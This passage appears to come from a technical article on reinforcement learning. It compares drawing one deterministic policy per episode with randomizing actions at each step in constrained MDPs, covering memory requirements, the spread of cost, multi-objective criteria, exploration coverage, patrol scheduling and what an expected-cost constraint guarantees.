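In the 10-step example, a step-by-step policy matches the lottery by tossing a fair coin to choose its first action and then repeating that action nine times. It has to remember the action because the state is the same at every step.

With more component policies, the agent can use Bayes' rule to track which of them the lottery could have drawn. Suppose the agent has passed through states $s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}$ with actions $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$, and write $h$ for this history. The updated probability of component policy $\pi_i$ is

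$$w_i(h)=\frac{w_i\prod_{k<t}\pi_i(a_k\mid s_k)}{\sum_j w_j\prod_{k<t}\pi_j(a_k\mid s_k)},$$

and in the current state $s_t$ the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid h,s_t)=\sum_i w_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid s_t).$$

The transition probabilities are the same under every component policy, so they cancel. For deterministic policies, each factor $\pi_i(a_k\mid s_k)$ is 0 or 1, so the agent removes every policy that would have acted differently at some point and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

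Suppose a lottery draws "fast, fast" with probability 0.4, "fast, slow" with 0.3 and "slow, slow" with 0.3. In state 1 the agent goes fast with probability 0.7. If it does, only the first two policies remain possible, so it goes fast in state 2 with probability $0.4/0.7=4/7$. If it goes slow in state 1, only "slow, slow" remains, so it also goes slow in state 2. The overall probability of going fast in state 2 is therefore $0.7\cdot 4/7=0.4$, the probability of drawing "fast, fast". The conversion formula for stationary policies averages these updated probabilities over all the histories that lead to a state, so it preserves the visits but loses the connection between choices.

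Reproducing a lottery over policies by randomizing actions can take memory that grows exponentially with the number of policies. Main and Randour prove this with a model that has a hub, $n$ numbered rooms and a final state. From the hub, the agent moves at random to one of the rooms or to the final state, and each room leads back to the hub. The lottery draws a number $m$ between 1 and $n$, all equally likely. Policy $m$ takes a special action in room $m$, a default action in every other room, and action $m$ in the final state. An agent that follows the lottery only has to remember the number drawn. An agent that randomizes only its actions has to remember every room where it took the default action, because taking it in room $k$ rules out action $k$ in the final state. This requires at least $2^n-1$ memory states, or 1,023 for ten policies.

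### From choices at each step to a lottery

To translate in the opposite direction, the agent can toss all ten coins before the episode starts, write down the results and follow the list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a deterministic schedule with one action for each step, and the agent draws each with probability 1/1,024. Tossing a coin at every step is therefore also equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies, but only two of these policies, "always fast" and "always slow", are stationary, while the others depend on the step number.

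Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) call lotteries of this kind "product-mixed" in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*. They treat a player as a team with one member for each decision, and each member draws a deterministic rule independently of the others. They prove that, with perfect recall, every lottery has an equivalent product-mixed one. Main and Randour handle endless runs with an infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1, which settles all of a policy's random choices in advance. For example, with one number per step, an agent that should go fast with probability 0.7 does so whenever that step's number is below 0.7.

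The same device shows that the two methods are closely related. In the two-state example, a number below 0.4 means "fast" in both states, a number between 0.4 and 0.7 means "fast" in state 1 and "slow" in state 2, and a higher number means "slow" in both. These are the three policies of the lottery above, with the same weights. If the agent draws from that lottery once per episode, it goes fast twice with probability 0.4. Drawing again before every step is exactly per-state randomization, and lowers that probability to 0.28. The same weights can be used for both methods only because the agent visits each state exactly once.

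### Controllers with limited memory

Kuhn's theorem allows lotteries over infinitely many policies with unlimited memory, and an endless run can require both. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions at every step. Each infinite sequence of actions then has probability zero. A lottery over a finite or countable list of deterministic policies would give at least one sequence a positive probability, so an equivalent lottery needs uncountably many policies. Almost all of these policies also need infinite memory. A deterministic policy with finite memory eventually returns to an earlier memory state, and its actions repeat in a cycle from then on. Only countably many sequences end in a cycle, so the probability that the coin tosses produce any of them is zero.

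The two methods are no longer equivalent for real controllers, which have finite memory. Main and Randour model such a controller as a Mealy machine, an automaton with a starting memory state, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for updating its memory. Each of these three parts can be random or deterministic, and Main and Randour worked out which combinations can reproduce the behavior of which others.

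| Where the controller uses chance | Distributions over runs that it can produce |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Those of a single deterministic policy |
| Starting memory only (a finite lottery) | More than with no chance |
| Actions only | Strictly more than with a finite lottery |
| Starting memory and actions | Strictly more than with actions only |
| Memory updates only | Some that the row above cannot produce, but not all of those that it can |
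| Memory updates and at least one other part | All that any finite controller can produce |

Randomizing the starting memory can let a finite-memory agent produce behavior that random actions alone cannot. Suppose the agent picks one of two biased coins at the start, with probabilities of heads of 0.3 and 0.7, and tosses the chosen coin forever. To imitate this without the initial draw, an agent would have to update its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule. Its probability of heads would then depend on how many more heads than tails have come up. That difference can take infinitely many values, and a finite memory cannot distinguish them all.

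### Matching averages with a finite lottery

A constrained problem usually concerns a few expected values rather than the whole distribution over runs, so finite lotteries are enough. In the same work as the commuter example, Main and Randour consider any list of $d$ payoffs, each of which can be any numerical function of the whole run. If every payoff has a finite expectation under every policy, then for any policy, some lottery over at most $d+1$ deterministic policies has the same expected payoffs. This also holds under partial observation, provided the agent remembers its observations and actions.

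The bound resembles Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's, which covers only totals that add up step by step. The bound here also allows payoffs such as the number of times the agent switches between actions or the probability of meeting a deadline, but the component policies may need memory. In the 10-step example, flipping a coin at every step gives 5 fast steps and 4.5 switches on average, since each of the nine later steps differs from the one before it with probability 1/2. The lottery between "always fast" and "always slow" has no switches, but a lottery that draws one of two other schedules with equal probability matches both averages. Both schedules have five fast steps, and one has four switches while the other has five.

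By Kuhn's theorem, every policy is equivalent to a possibly infinite lottery over deterministic policies, so its expected payoffs are an average of the expected payoffs of those policies. If finite lotteries could not come close to these values, some weighted sum of the payoffs would have a higher expectation under this policy than under any deterministic one. That is impossible, since an average cannot exceed all the values that go into it. Points on the edge of the set of achievable payoffs need a finer argument, which compares payoffs in order of priority. Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets then reduces the number of policies in the lottery to $d+1$. The set need not be a polytope. Main and Randour give an example with two rewards that have different discount factors, where the set has infinitely many corners.

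The condition on expectations matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it waits, but keeps the total only if it eventually stops. A lottery that waits $2^r$ steps with probability $2^{-(r+1)}$, for $r=0,1,2,\dots$, has an infinite expected payoff because every term adds 1/2, whereas every finite lottery has a finite expected payoff. Finite lotteries can still get arbitrarily close to the expected payoffs of any policy, which in this example means that their expected payoffs can be made arbitrarily large.

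*A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals* (Main and Randour, 2024) gives enough numbers to work out the commuter's problem in full. Cycling to work takes 30 time units. Each attempt to take the train fails with probability 3/4, and a failed attempt takes 5 units and leaves the commuter at home. A successful attempt gets the commuter to work in 10 units. The goals are a better than 90% chance of arriving within 40 units and an average travel time below 27 units.

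The commuter chooses only when to give up on the train, so a deterministic strategy is a number of attempts $\ell$, possibly infinite. A commuter who never gives up fails three times on average and takes an average of $3\cdot 5+10=25$ units. After $\ell$ failures, switching to cycling takes 5 units longer on average than continuing to try the train, so the average for this strategy is $25+5(3/4)^\ell$ units.

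| Strategy | Average time | Chance of arriving within 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at once | 30 | 100% |
| Two attempts, then cycle | 27.8 | 100% |
| Three attempts, then cycle | 27.1 | 57.8% |
| Four attempts, then cycle | 26.6 | 68.4% |
| Always the train | 25 | 86.7% |
| Equal chance of "two attempts, then cycle" and "always the train" | 26.4 | 93.3% |

After three failures it is too late to cycle, because the trip would take $15+30=45$ units. An average below 27 requires at least four attempts, and then the chance of arriving on time is at most 86.7%, so no deterministic strategy meets both goals. The lottery in the last row meets both, as does any lottery between the same two strategies that chooses "always the train" with a probability between 0.29 and 0.74.

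Both strategies begin with two attempts at the train, so the commuter can wait until the second failure to toss a coin. The toss then decides whether to cycle or keep trying the train until an attempt succeeds. A commuter without memory, who tosses the same biased coin before every attempt, cannot meet both goals. An average below 27 requires a probability of cycling below 1/7 at each decision, which keeps the chance of arriving on time below 87%. The equivalence of averages does not extend to the chance of arriving on time, because that chance depends on how much time the commuter has already lost, which the state "at home" does not record.

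### What an observer can foresee

An observer who knows the lottery can apply the same Bayesian update to predict the agent. In the 10-step example, the first action reveals the other nine, but if the agent tosses a coin at every step, the first nine actions give no information about the tenth.

With $n$ deterministic component policies, an observer who sees both states and actions can be unsure of at most $n-1$ actions in a run, however long it lasts. The observer is unsure only when the remaining policies disagree, and each time that happens the agent's action eliminates at least one of them. When two policies differ in a single state, as they can at an optimum with one constraint, the agent's action on its first visit to that state shows which policy was drawn. In the commuter example, the observer learns this at the third decision, after two attempts at the train that fit both policies.

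An agent that draws its policy in advance can still be unpredictable. Its predictability depends on how many component policies match its actions so far but prescribe different next actions. In a lottery over all 1,024 schedules, two schedules remain possible after nine steps, and they prescribe different actions for the last step. Predictability does no harm in an ordinary MDP, where the transition probabilities do not depend on what anyone expects the agent to do. It becomes a problem when somebody can observe the agent's behaviour and exploit it.

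### Patrols with the same coverage

Fare inspection is one such case. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) designed random patrols for the Los Angeles Metro, which had no ticket gates at the time, because fare evaders could exploit any regular pattern. A patrol is a route through stations and times, and there are trillions of possible routes, so a linear program chooses only the coverage, meaning the expected number of inspections on each leg of the timetable. This is the patrol's occupancy measure. A second procedure turns the coverage into a lottery over complete routes by subtracting one weighted route at a time, much as Denardo and colleagues do with policies. *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach* (2021) also uses a lottery, drawing patrol routes once per day.

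The coverage does not determine the routes. Yin and colleagues give an example with stations A, B and C in a row, where a patrol rides for two hours and reaches B after the first. One pair of routes turns back at B, and the other pair rides straight through. With equal probabilities, both pairs cover the same four legs equally often, but turning back means changing trains. Officers could also toss a coin at B, which again gives the same coverage:

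| Plan | Possible routes | Average changes of train | Does the first leg reveal the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, turning back | A–B–A, C–B–C | 1 | Yes |
| Lottery, riding through | A–B–C, C–B–A | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss at B | All four | 0.5 | No |

The lottery without changes is the easiest to carry out, but a passenger who knows the plan and sees the officers board at A can tell that they will continue to C. *TRUSTS* does not model this risk. It assumes that riders take the same trip every day, know the average probability of inspection and buy a ticket if the expected fine exceeds the fare. For such riders, only the daily draw has to be unpredictable.

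Working with coverage alone caused two practical problems. The program limited only the average length of a patrol, so with a limit of one hour it could send out a two-hour patrol half the time and no patrol otherwise. It also produced routes with too many changes for officers to follow reliably. Yin and colleagues solved both by adding history to the state. They made copies of each combination of station and time, with each copy recording when the patrol started and what it did last. The program could then exclude long patrols and penalize each change, including moves between trains and stations.

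On the Red Line, 68.9% of the four-hour patrols had more than 20 changes without a penalty. In simulations, a small penalty reduced this to 31.2% and kept 99.7% of the revenue, while a larger penalty eliminated such patrols and kept 97.0% of the revenue. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department tried one four-hour patrol on each of two days in January 2012, one with four changes and the other with five. The officers made every change, checked 851 fares and cited 41 people. This shows that officers could follow the schedules, but two shifts with no comparison group cannot show whether the schedules deterred fare evasion.

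## How reward and cost are spread over single episodes

In the 10-step example both methods have an expected cost of 5, but under the lottery no episode ever costs 5. Each episode costs either 0 or 10, with probability 1/2 each. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step, the cost $C$ of an episode is the number of heads in ten tosses, which has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(C=k)=\binom{10}{k}\frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

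The cost is then exactly 5 in about 25% of episodes and between 3 and 7 in 89%. Every fast step adds 1 to both the reward and the cost, so the two have the same distribution.

The variance, which is the expected squared distance from the average, is $5^2=25$ for the lottery. For the coin tosses it is the sum of ten variances of 1/4, or 2.5. Tossing at every step is safer against high costs, since the probability that an episode costs 8 or more is $56/1{,}024$, or 5.5%, compared with 50% under the lottery. But tossing also raises the probability that an episode has any cost from 50% to 99.9%.

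| Limit on the cost of one episode | Chance of exceeding it, lottery | Chance of exceeding it, toss at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 37.7% |
| 7 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 50% | 0.1% |

The lottery exceeds the limit less often than the tosses when the limit is 4 or lower, and more often when it is from 5 to 9. Over many episodes the total cost is about the same, but all of the lottery's cost falls in half of the episodes. This is better if the first unit of cost does most of the harm, as with a secret that can leak only once, and worse if each further unit does more harm than the last, as when a motor overheats.

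The difference is larger when the limit on expected cost is tight. Suppose the expected cost may not exceed 1, so the agent goes fast with probability 0.1. With the lottery, one episode in ten has the maximum cost of 10. With a separate draw at each step, 65% of episodes have some cost, but only one in ten billion has a cost of 10.

### Where the variance comes from

The law of total variance splits the variance of a lottery's cost into two parts:

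$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\sum_i w_i\operatorname{Var}_i(C)+\sum_i w_i\big(V_c(\pi_i)-V_c\big)^2.$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}_i(C)$ is the variance of the cost under component policy $\pi_i$. The first sum is the variance that remains after the agent draws a policy, and the second comes from differences between the policies' expected costs. In the 10-step example, nothing is uncertain after the draw, so the first sum is zero and the second is 25. Per-state randomization uses a single policy, so all of its variance arises during the episode.

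Both parts matter when transitions are random. In the earlier example, action A returns to the same state with probability 1/2 and action B always ends the episode. If each use of A costs 1, "always A" has an expected cost of 2 and a variance of 2, while "always B" always has a cost of 0. For the 50/50 lottery, the first sum is $\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 0=1$. The second is also 1, because each policy's expected cost is 1 away from the overall average, so the lottery's variance is 2. The equivalent stationary policy, which chooses A with probability 2/3 at each visit, has the same expected cost but a variance of 1.

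The gap grows with the length of the episode. In the 10-step example, the cost of each step has a variance of 1/4 under both methods. With separate tosses, these variances add up to $n/4$ over $n$ steps. Under the lottery, all the steps match, so the cost of the episode is $n$ times the cost of one step and its variance is $n^2/4$. Over 100 steps, the standard deviation is 5 for the tosses and 50 for the lottery.

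### Lotteries that spread cost less

A lottery can also make the cost more predictable. Suppose an episode passes through two states in turn. In each state the agent can take a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, or a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost may not exceed 1/2 in either state. The agent does best by taking the risky action with probability 1/2 in each state, for an expected total reward of 1. These probabilities determine the occupancy measure, but more than one lottery can produce it, as the earlier examples of splitting showed.

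| Method | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over (risky, safe) and (safe, risky) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Independent toss in each state | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Lottery over (risky, risky) and (safe, safe) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

Other lotteries fall between these rows. If $q$ is the probability of (risky, risky), then (safe, safe) must also have probability $q$, and the other two policies have probability $\tfrac12-q$ each. The variance is $2q$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The first lottery has no variance because both of its policies cost exactly 1.

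The same effect appears with unequal probabilities. In the earlier problem where the agent goes fast with probability 0.7 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, let each fast step cost 1. The total cost of an episode then has a variance of 0.45 with independent draws, 0.69 with the lottery that starts with "fast, fast", and 0.09 with the one that starts with "fast, slow".

No such choice exists in the 10-step example because it has only one state, and a stationary deterministic policy can offset a risky action only by taking a safe one in a different state.

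With a single limit on total cost, the two policies in an optimal mixture that needs randomization always differ in average cost, because one must be above the limit and the other below it. Even so, drawing one policy per episode has no disadvantage if the two policies differ in only one state and no episode visits that state more than once. It then produces exactly the same distribution over episodes as drawing the action on arrival at that state.

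### Objectives that depend on the spread

Expected reward and expected cost ignore all these differences, but many objectives do not. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent collects several kinds of reward at once, a utility function $u$ states how much the user values each combination of totals. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, distinguish two ways to apply it. If $R$ is the list of totals from one episode, the two criteria are

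$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big].$$

The utility of the expected return averages the returns over episodes and then applies the utility function $u$. It suits a user who cares about the balance of reward and cost over many episodes. The expected utility of the return applies $u$ to each episode's return and then averages the results. The two are equal when $u$ is a weighted sum of reward and cost, and can differ widely otherwise.

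For example, suppose each fast step in the 10-step problem produces a left shoe and each slow step a right shoe, and the user values only pairs, so $u$ is the smaller of the two totals. Both methods make five of each on average, so the utility of the expected return is 5 for both. But under the lottery every episode yields ten shoes for the same foot, so the expected utility is 0. Tossing a coin at every step yields 3.77 pairs on average, and a fixed schedule of five fast and five slow steps always yields 5. If the user valued the larger total instead, the order would reverse, with an expected utility of 10 for the lottery, 6.23 for the coin tosses and 5 for the schedule.

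The right criterion depends on whether good episodes can make up for bad ones. Hayes and colleagues compare a commuter with a flexible employer, for whom early days make up for late ones, with another who pays a fine whenever he is late. The first should look at average returns and the second at the utility of each trip. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about one outcome and gains nothing from a good average across other patients.

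Lotteries are especially useful under the first criterion. Multi-objective learning has used them since 2009 under the name "mixture policies". Hayes and colleagues explain that a finite set of stationary deterministic policies, each optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives, is enough to build an optimal mixture for any utility function that increases with every objective. Each policy in the set comes from solving an ordinary MDP, which leaves only the weights to choose.

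Finding a good deterministic policy for the same criterion is harder. Ding and colleagues point out that when transitions are random, the right action in one run depends on the returns of all the other runs that could have occurred. A learning method that judges actions by what has happened in the current run lacks that information. They cite one algorithm that usually finds the optimum in small test problems, but it must store values for whole histories, and its memory use grows exponentially with the number of states.

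Under the second criterion a lottery has no advantage, because its expected utility is a weighted average of its components' expected utilities and cannot exceed that of the best component. Tossing a coin at every step can beat every stationary deterministic policy, as it does with the shoes (3.77 pairs against none), but it cannot beat every deterministic policy with memory. The coin tosses amount to a lottery over 1,024 schedules, and at least one of those schedules must do as well as their average. An agent that maximizes expected utility has to keep track of the rewards it has collected, because the value of another left shoe depends on how many it has already made. It does not need to do this when the objective is a plain sum.

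Hayes and colleagues also warn that randomization is sometimes unacceptable regardless of its effect on the averages. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and nobody should run a dam with a policy that sometimes empties the reservoir and floods the town below. The patients object to the random choice itself, and might do so even if both medicines were equally good. The problem at the dam is the flood, and a deterministic policy that caused one in rare weather would be just as bad. Scoring each episode separately, with a very low utility for a flood, addresses the concern about flooding but not the patients' objection to random choice.

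### Coverage on average and coverage in one run

In exploration too, the average can hide what happens in single runs. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) study an agent that has no reward and tries to visit all states as evenly as possible. They measure evenness by entropy, which is highest when all states are visited equally often. Their algorithm builds a lottery over policies by repeatedly adding a policy that favours states the current lottery rarely visits. They prove that the entropy of the lottery's expected visits comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. The guarantee does not cover single runs, so a lottery can satisfy it even if each of its policies stays in a different corner of the environment.

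Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, illustrate the problem with two rooms. The agent starts in the middle and has just enough steps to visit every state in a single episode, by touring one room, returning to the middle and touring the other. A stationary policy cannot tell the second decision from the first, so to cover both rooms equally on average it has to toss a coin each time. In half of all episodes the agent then tours the same room twice. A lottery over stationary deterministic policies does worse, because the agent always repeats its first choice. Counting only the shares of visits that go to the left and right rooms, and measuring entropy in bits, the results are:

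| Method | Episodes that cover both rooms | Entropy of the average visits | Average entropy of one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over "always left" and "always right" | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss at each decision | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| One room, then the other | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The average entropy of state visits within one episode can never exceed the entropy of state visits averaged over episodes. This follows from Jensen's inequality because entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions is at least as even as the two are on average. Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory always maximizes the average entropy of one episode. If the best policy without memory has to randomize at some point in an episode, it does strictly worse from there on. However, finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard.

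In the two-room example, a step counter would be enough if the rooms are equally large, because the second decision then always comes at the same step. A step counter is not enough in general. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that for some objectives scored on a single run, every stationary policy is worse than some policy that uses the step number, and every step-dependent policy is worse than some policy that uses the full history. They add a record of the agent's visits so far to the state, so that the agent can plan by searching through possible continuations of the current run.

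How much the spread matters also depends on how many episodes count together. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a policy optimized for infinitely many episodes can be significantly worse than the best one when only a few count. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, relate the gap directly to variance. Let $f$ be a convex function of the visit shares that the agent tries to minimize, and let $\hat x_K$ be the shares in $K$ independent runs taken together. If $f$ curves upward everywhere with a strength of at least $c$, then

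$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat x_K)\big]-f\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat x_K]\big)\;\ge\;\frac{c}{2K}\sum_{s,a}\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat x_1(s,a)\big].$$

The left side is the amount by which the many-episode objective overstates the policy's performance. Santos and colleagues state the result for stationary policies, but the argument requires only that the runs be independent, so the result also holds for a lottery if the agent draws a new policy for each episode.

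In the 10-step example, let $f$ be the sum of the squared shares of fast and slow steps, which is lowest, at 0.5, when the shares are equal. For this function the inequality is an equality. In a single episode, $f$ is always 1 under the lottery and averages 0.55 under the coin tosses. If the shares are computed over ten lottery episodes together, the average excess over the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the same as for one episode of coin tosses.

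Users may also care about more than the average score of a run. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, consider a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may break on the way to the third. If it tries to reach the third room, its coverage is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor. If it moves back and forth between the first two rooms, its coverage is always mediocre. To compare such distributions they use the entropic risk measure,

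$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big],$$

where $Z$ is the quantity to be minimized. For $\beta$ near zero this is close to the ordinary average, and larger values give more weight to bad outcomes. The robot should try for the third room when $\beta$ is small and stay away when it is large.

In the 10-step example, the measure applied to cost approaches 5 for both methods as $\beta$ approaches 0. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 6.2 for the lottery and 5.1 for the coin tosses, and at $\beta=1$ it is 9.3 and 6.2. The coin tosses give the lower value at every positive $\beta$ because the exponential penalizes high costs more than it rewards low ones. The measure is therefore unsuitable for a user who mainly wants to avoid any cost at all, since the lottery is better for that purpose.

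### When the occupancy measure determines the runs

A theorem in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these examples. It states that two policies have the same occupancy measure if and only if they have the same probability distribution over runs, which the paper calls a trajectory lottery. If this held for all policies, drawing one policy per episode and tossing a coin at each state would have to produce the same distribution over runs in these examples.

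The theorem covers only stationary policies, and the proof depends on this. The conversion formula recovers a stationary policy's action probabilities from its occupancy measure, and those probabilities determine the distribution over runs. So each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy, apart from what the policy would do in states it never reaches. A policy lottery with the same occupancy measure is usually not stationary. As Hazan and colleagues note, its actions are not independent given the states, because they all depend on the same draw.

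Subramani and colleagues show that, for stationary policies, a function of several expected returns can reproduce any ranking based on expected utility if there are enough reward functions, for example one for every combination of state, action and next state. This is no longer possible when policies can use lotteries or memory. Subramani and colleagues point to reward machines, which record some feature of the history and can give different rewards for the same action depending on that record. In the 10-step example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every switch between fast and slow would reward the coin tosses but not the lottery, although the two have the same occupancy measure.

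The replacement also fails in the other direction, even for stationary policies. A user might want a particular run to have a probability of at least 50% and not care how much higher it is. A function of expected returns can express this preference, but an expected utility cannot, because if it increases with the run's probability at all, it keeps increasing above 50%.

Subramani and colleagues connect such cases to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. When only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking of distributions over runs that no expected utility can reproduce violates at least one of these axioms. The independence axiom, for example, requires that a user who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third option.

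A limit on expected cost breaks this rule. In the 10-step example, "always slow" is permissible and "always fast" is not, so the constrained problem ranks "always slow" higher. Mixing each policy half and half with "always slow" reverses the ranking. The first remains "always slow", with a reward of 0, and the second becomes the 50/50 lottery, which meets the limit and earns 5. A user who budgets over many episodes can reasonably accept this reversal, since low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. If there will be only one episode, it may cost 10 with no others to offset it.

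## What an expected constraint promises before and after the draw

In the 10-step example, an agent that follows the 50/50 lottery has an expected cost of 5 until it draws a policy. From then on its expected cost is either 0 or 10, and nothing later in the episode changes it. Whether the agent meets a limit of 5 therefore depends on when one takes the average. If $C$ is the cost of the episode and $d$ is the limit, "the agent meets the constraint" can mean any of these:

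$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}[C\mid\text{policy drawn}]\le d,\qquad C\le d.$$

The expected cost before the draw averages over all the randomness in the problem. The expected cost after the draw takes the policy as fixed and averages over the remaining randomness, such as the transitions. The realized cost $C$ is the cost of a single run. If the realized cost is within the limit in every run, both expected costs are too. If the expected cost after the draw is within the limit for every policy that could be drawn, so is the expected cost before the draw. Neither implication works in reverse. A constrained MDP limits only the expected cost before the draw. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists keeping the realized cost within the limit with probability one as a separate, stricter problem.

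| Policy in the 10-step example | Expected cost before the draw | Expected cost after the draw | Episodes that cost more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over "always fast" and "always slow" | 5 | 0 or 10 | 50% |
| Fair coin at every step | 5 | 5 (no policy to draw) | 37.7% |
| Five fast steps, then five slow | 5 | 5 (no policy to draw) | 0% |

Realized cost can exceed the limit even if the agent never randomizes. In the earlier example, action A returns to the same state with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the episode. If each use of A costs 1 and the limit is 2, always taking A meets the limit on average, but a quarter of episodes cost 3 or more.

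An expected limit does promise something about single episodes. If costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C\ge k\,d)\le\frac1k.$$

At most half of all episodes can therefore cost twice the limit or more. The 50/50 lottery reaches this bound, so by this measure it is as bad as an expected limit allows. If a policy's expected cost equals the limit $d$, it can keep every episode within the limit only if every episode costs exactly $d$, because any episode below $d$ would have to be offset by one above it.

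### Why some component policy must break the limit

Suppose a lottery meets the limit before the draw and earns more than any deterministic policy that meets the limit on its own. Let $R$ be the highest expected reward among those feasible deterministic policies. The lottery's expected reward is a weighted average of its components' rewards, so

$$\sum_i w_i\,V_r(\pi_i)>R$$

means that at least one component earns more than $R$. That component must break the limit, because no feasible deterministic policy earns more than $R$. A lottery that improves on every feasible deterministic policy thus owes its advantage to a policy that the agent could not follow in every episode.

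If a mixture meets a single limit on average, at least one of its component policies must also meet that limit, but with several limits every component can break at least one. Suppose each fast step in the 10-step example adds a unit of heat and each slow step a unit of delay, and neither total may exceed 5 on average. The 50/50 lottery meets both limits before the draw, but after the draw every episode exceeds one of them by 5.

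The limit does restrict how often the agent can draw an infeasible policy. If a lottery draws a policy that exceeds the limit by $e$ with probability $w$, and otherwise one that stays below it by $s$, then $w\,e\le(1-w)\,s$, and hence

$$w\le\frac{s}{s+e}.$$

For "always fast" and "always slow", $e$ and $s$ are both 5, so $w$ can be at most 1/2. But the formula does not bound $e$. With $s=5$, in almost 1% of episodes the agent may follow a policy whose cost is 500 above the limit.

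### The same test for a toss at every step

A fair comparison must apply the same test to per-state randomization. Flipping a fair coin at every step is equivalent to drawing one of 1,024 equally likely schedules, and 386 of these have more than five fast steps. When the limit is 5, this excess is unnecessary, because the schedule with five fast steps earns just as much without exceeding the limit.

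If the limit is 4.5, some excess is unavoidable. The best schedule within the limit has four fast steps and earns 4, while a random policy can earn 4.5. By the proof above, any policy that earns more than 4 must sometimes follow a schedule that breaks the limit, wherever the randomness enters. These policies all earn 4.5:

| Policy | Episodes that cost more than 4.5 | Average excess in those episodes |
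|---|---|---|
| "Always fast" with probability 0.45, otherwise "always slow" | 45% | 5.5 |
| Fast with probability 0.45 at each step | 49.6% | 1.3 |
| Equal chance of a schedule with four fast steps and one with five | 50% | 0.5 |

Randomizing actions at each state exceeds the limit slightly more often than drawing one stationary deterministic policy per episode, but by a much smaller amount. The excess is smallest when the policy is drawn from a set whose actions can also depend on the number of steps taken.

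A lottery over schedules determines any excess over the limit before the first step, whereas tossing a fair coin at every step determines it gradually. Each toss moves the expected cost of the whole episode up or down by half a unit. After one fast step, the expected cost is $1+9\cdot\tfrac12=5.5$. Recalculating after the first step will therefore give an expected cost above the limit of 5 half the time, although the agent is still following the same stationary policy.

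Sometimes the two methods differ only in when the agent randomizes. In the earlier example with the states left and right, the agent acts on the infeasible policy "move" just as often whether it draws a policy before the episode or tosses a coin at the first step.

### StepMix and EpsMix

Li and colleagues compare the two methods directly in a learning problem. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, but it has a baseline policy whose expected reward is above a threshold. With high probability, the agent's expected reward must stay at or above that threshold in every episode while it learns, so good early episodes cannot make up for bad later ones.

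Both algorithms estimate the transitions from past runs and compute an optimistic policy, which would be the best one if all uncertain estimates turned out favourably. They also compute a pessimistic estimate of each policy's reward. The agent follows the optimistic policy if its pessimistic estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, the algorithms mix the optimistic policy with the baseline in different ways.

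EpsMix draws either the baseline or the optimistic policy before the episode and follows it throughout. It sets the probabilities so that the weighted average of the two policies' pessimistic estimates equals the threshold. StepMix builds candidate policies that follow the baseline for some number of steps and then switch to the optimistic policy. It finds the candidate with the earliest switch that still looks safe on the pessimistic estimate, then mixes it with the candidate that switches one step earlier, setting the probabilities by the same rule. If the agent has so little data that even the baseline looks unsafe, both algorithms follow the baseline.

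Li and colleagues prove that the two algorithms satisfy the constraint with high probability and have regret of the same order. Regret is the total expected reward that the agent loses by not following the optimal policy from the start. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, its leading term is

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This is the best possible order even without a constraint. The constraint adds a term that barely grows with $T$, but that term becomes large if the baseline is only just above the threshold.

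Li and colleagues also tested the algorithms in a random environment with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, using ten trials per setting. Both converged to the optimal policy without violating the constraint, and EpsMix was slightly faster. An algorithm without the constraint fell below the threshold in early episodes. The test tracked expected reward, so it does not show how often single runs fell below the threshold.

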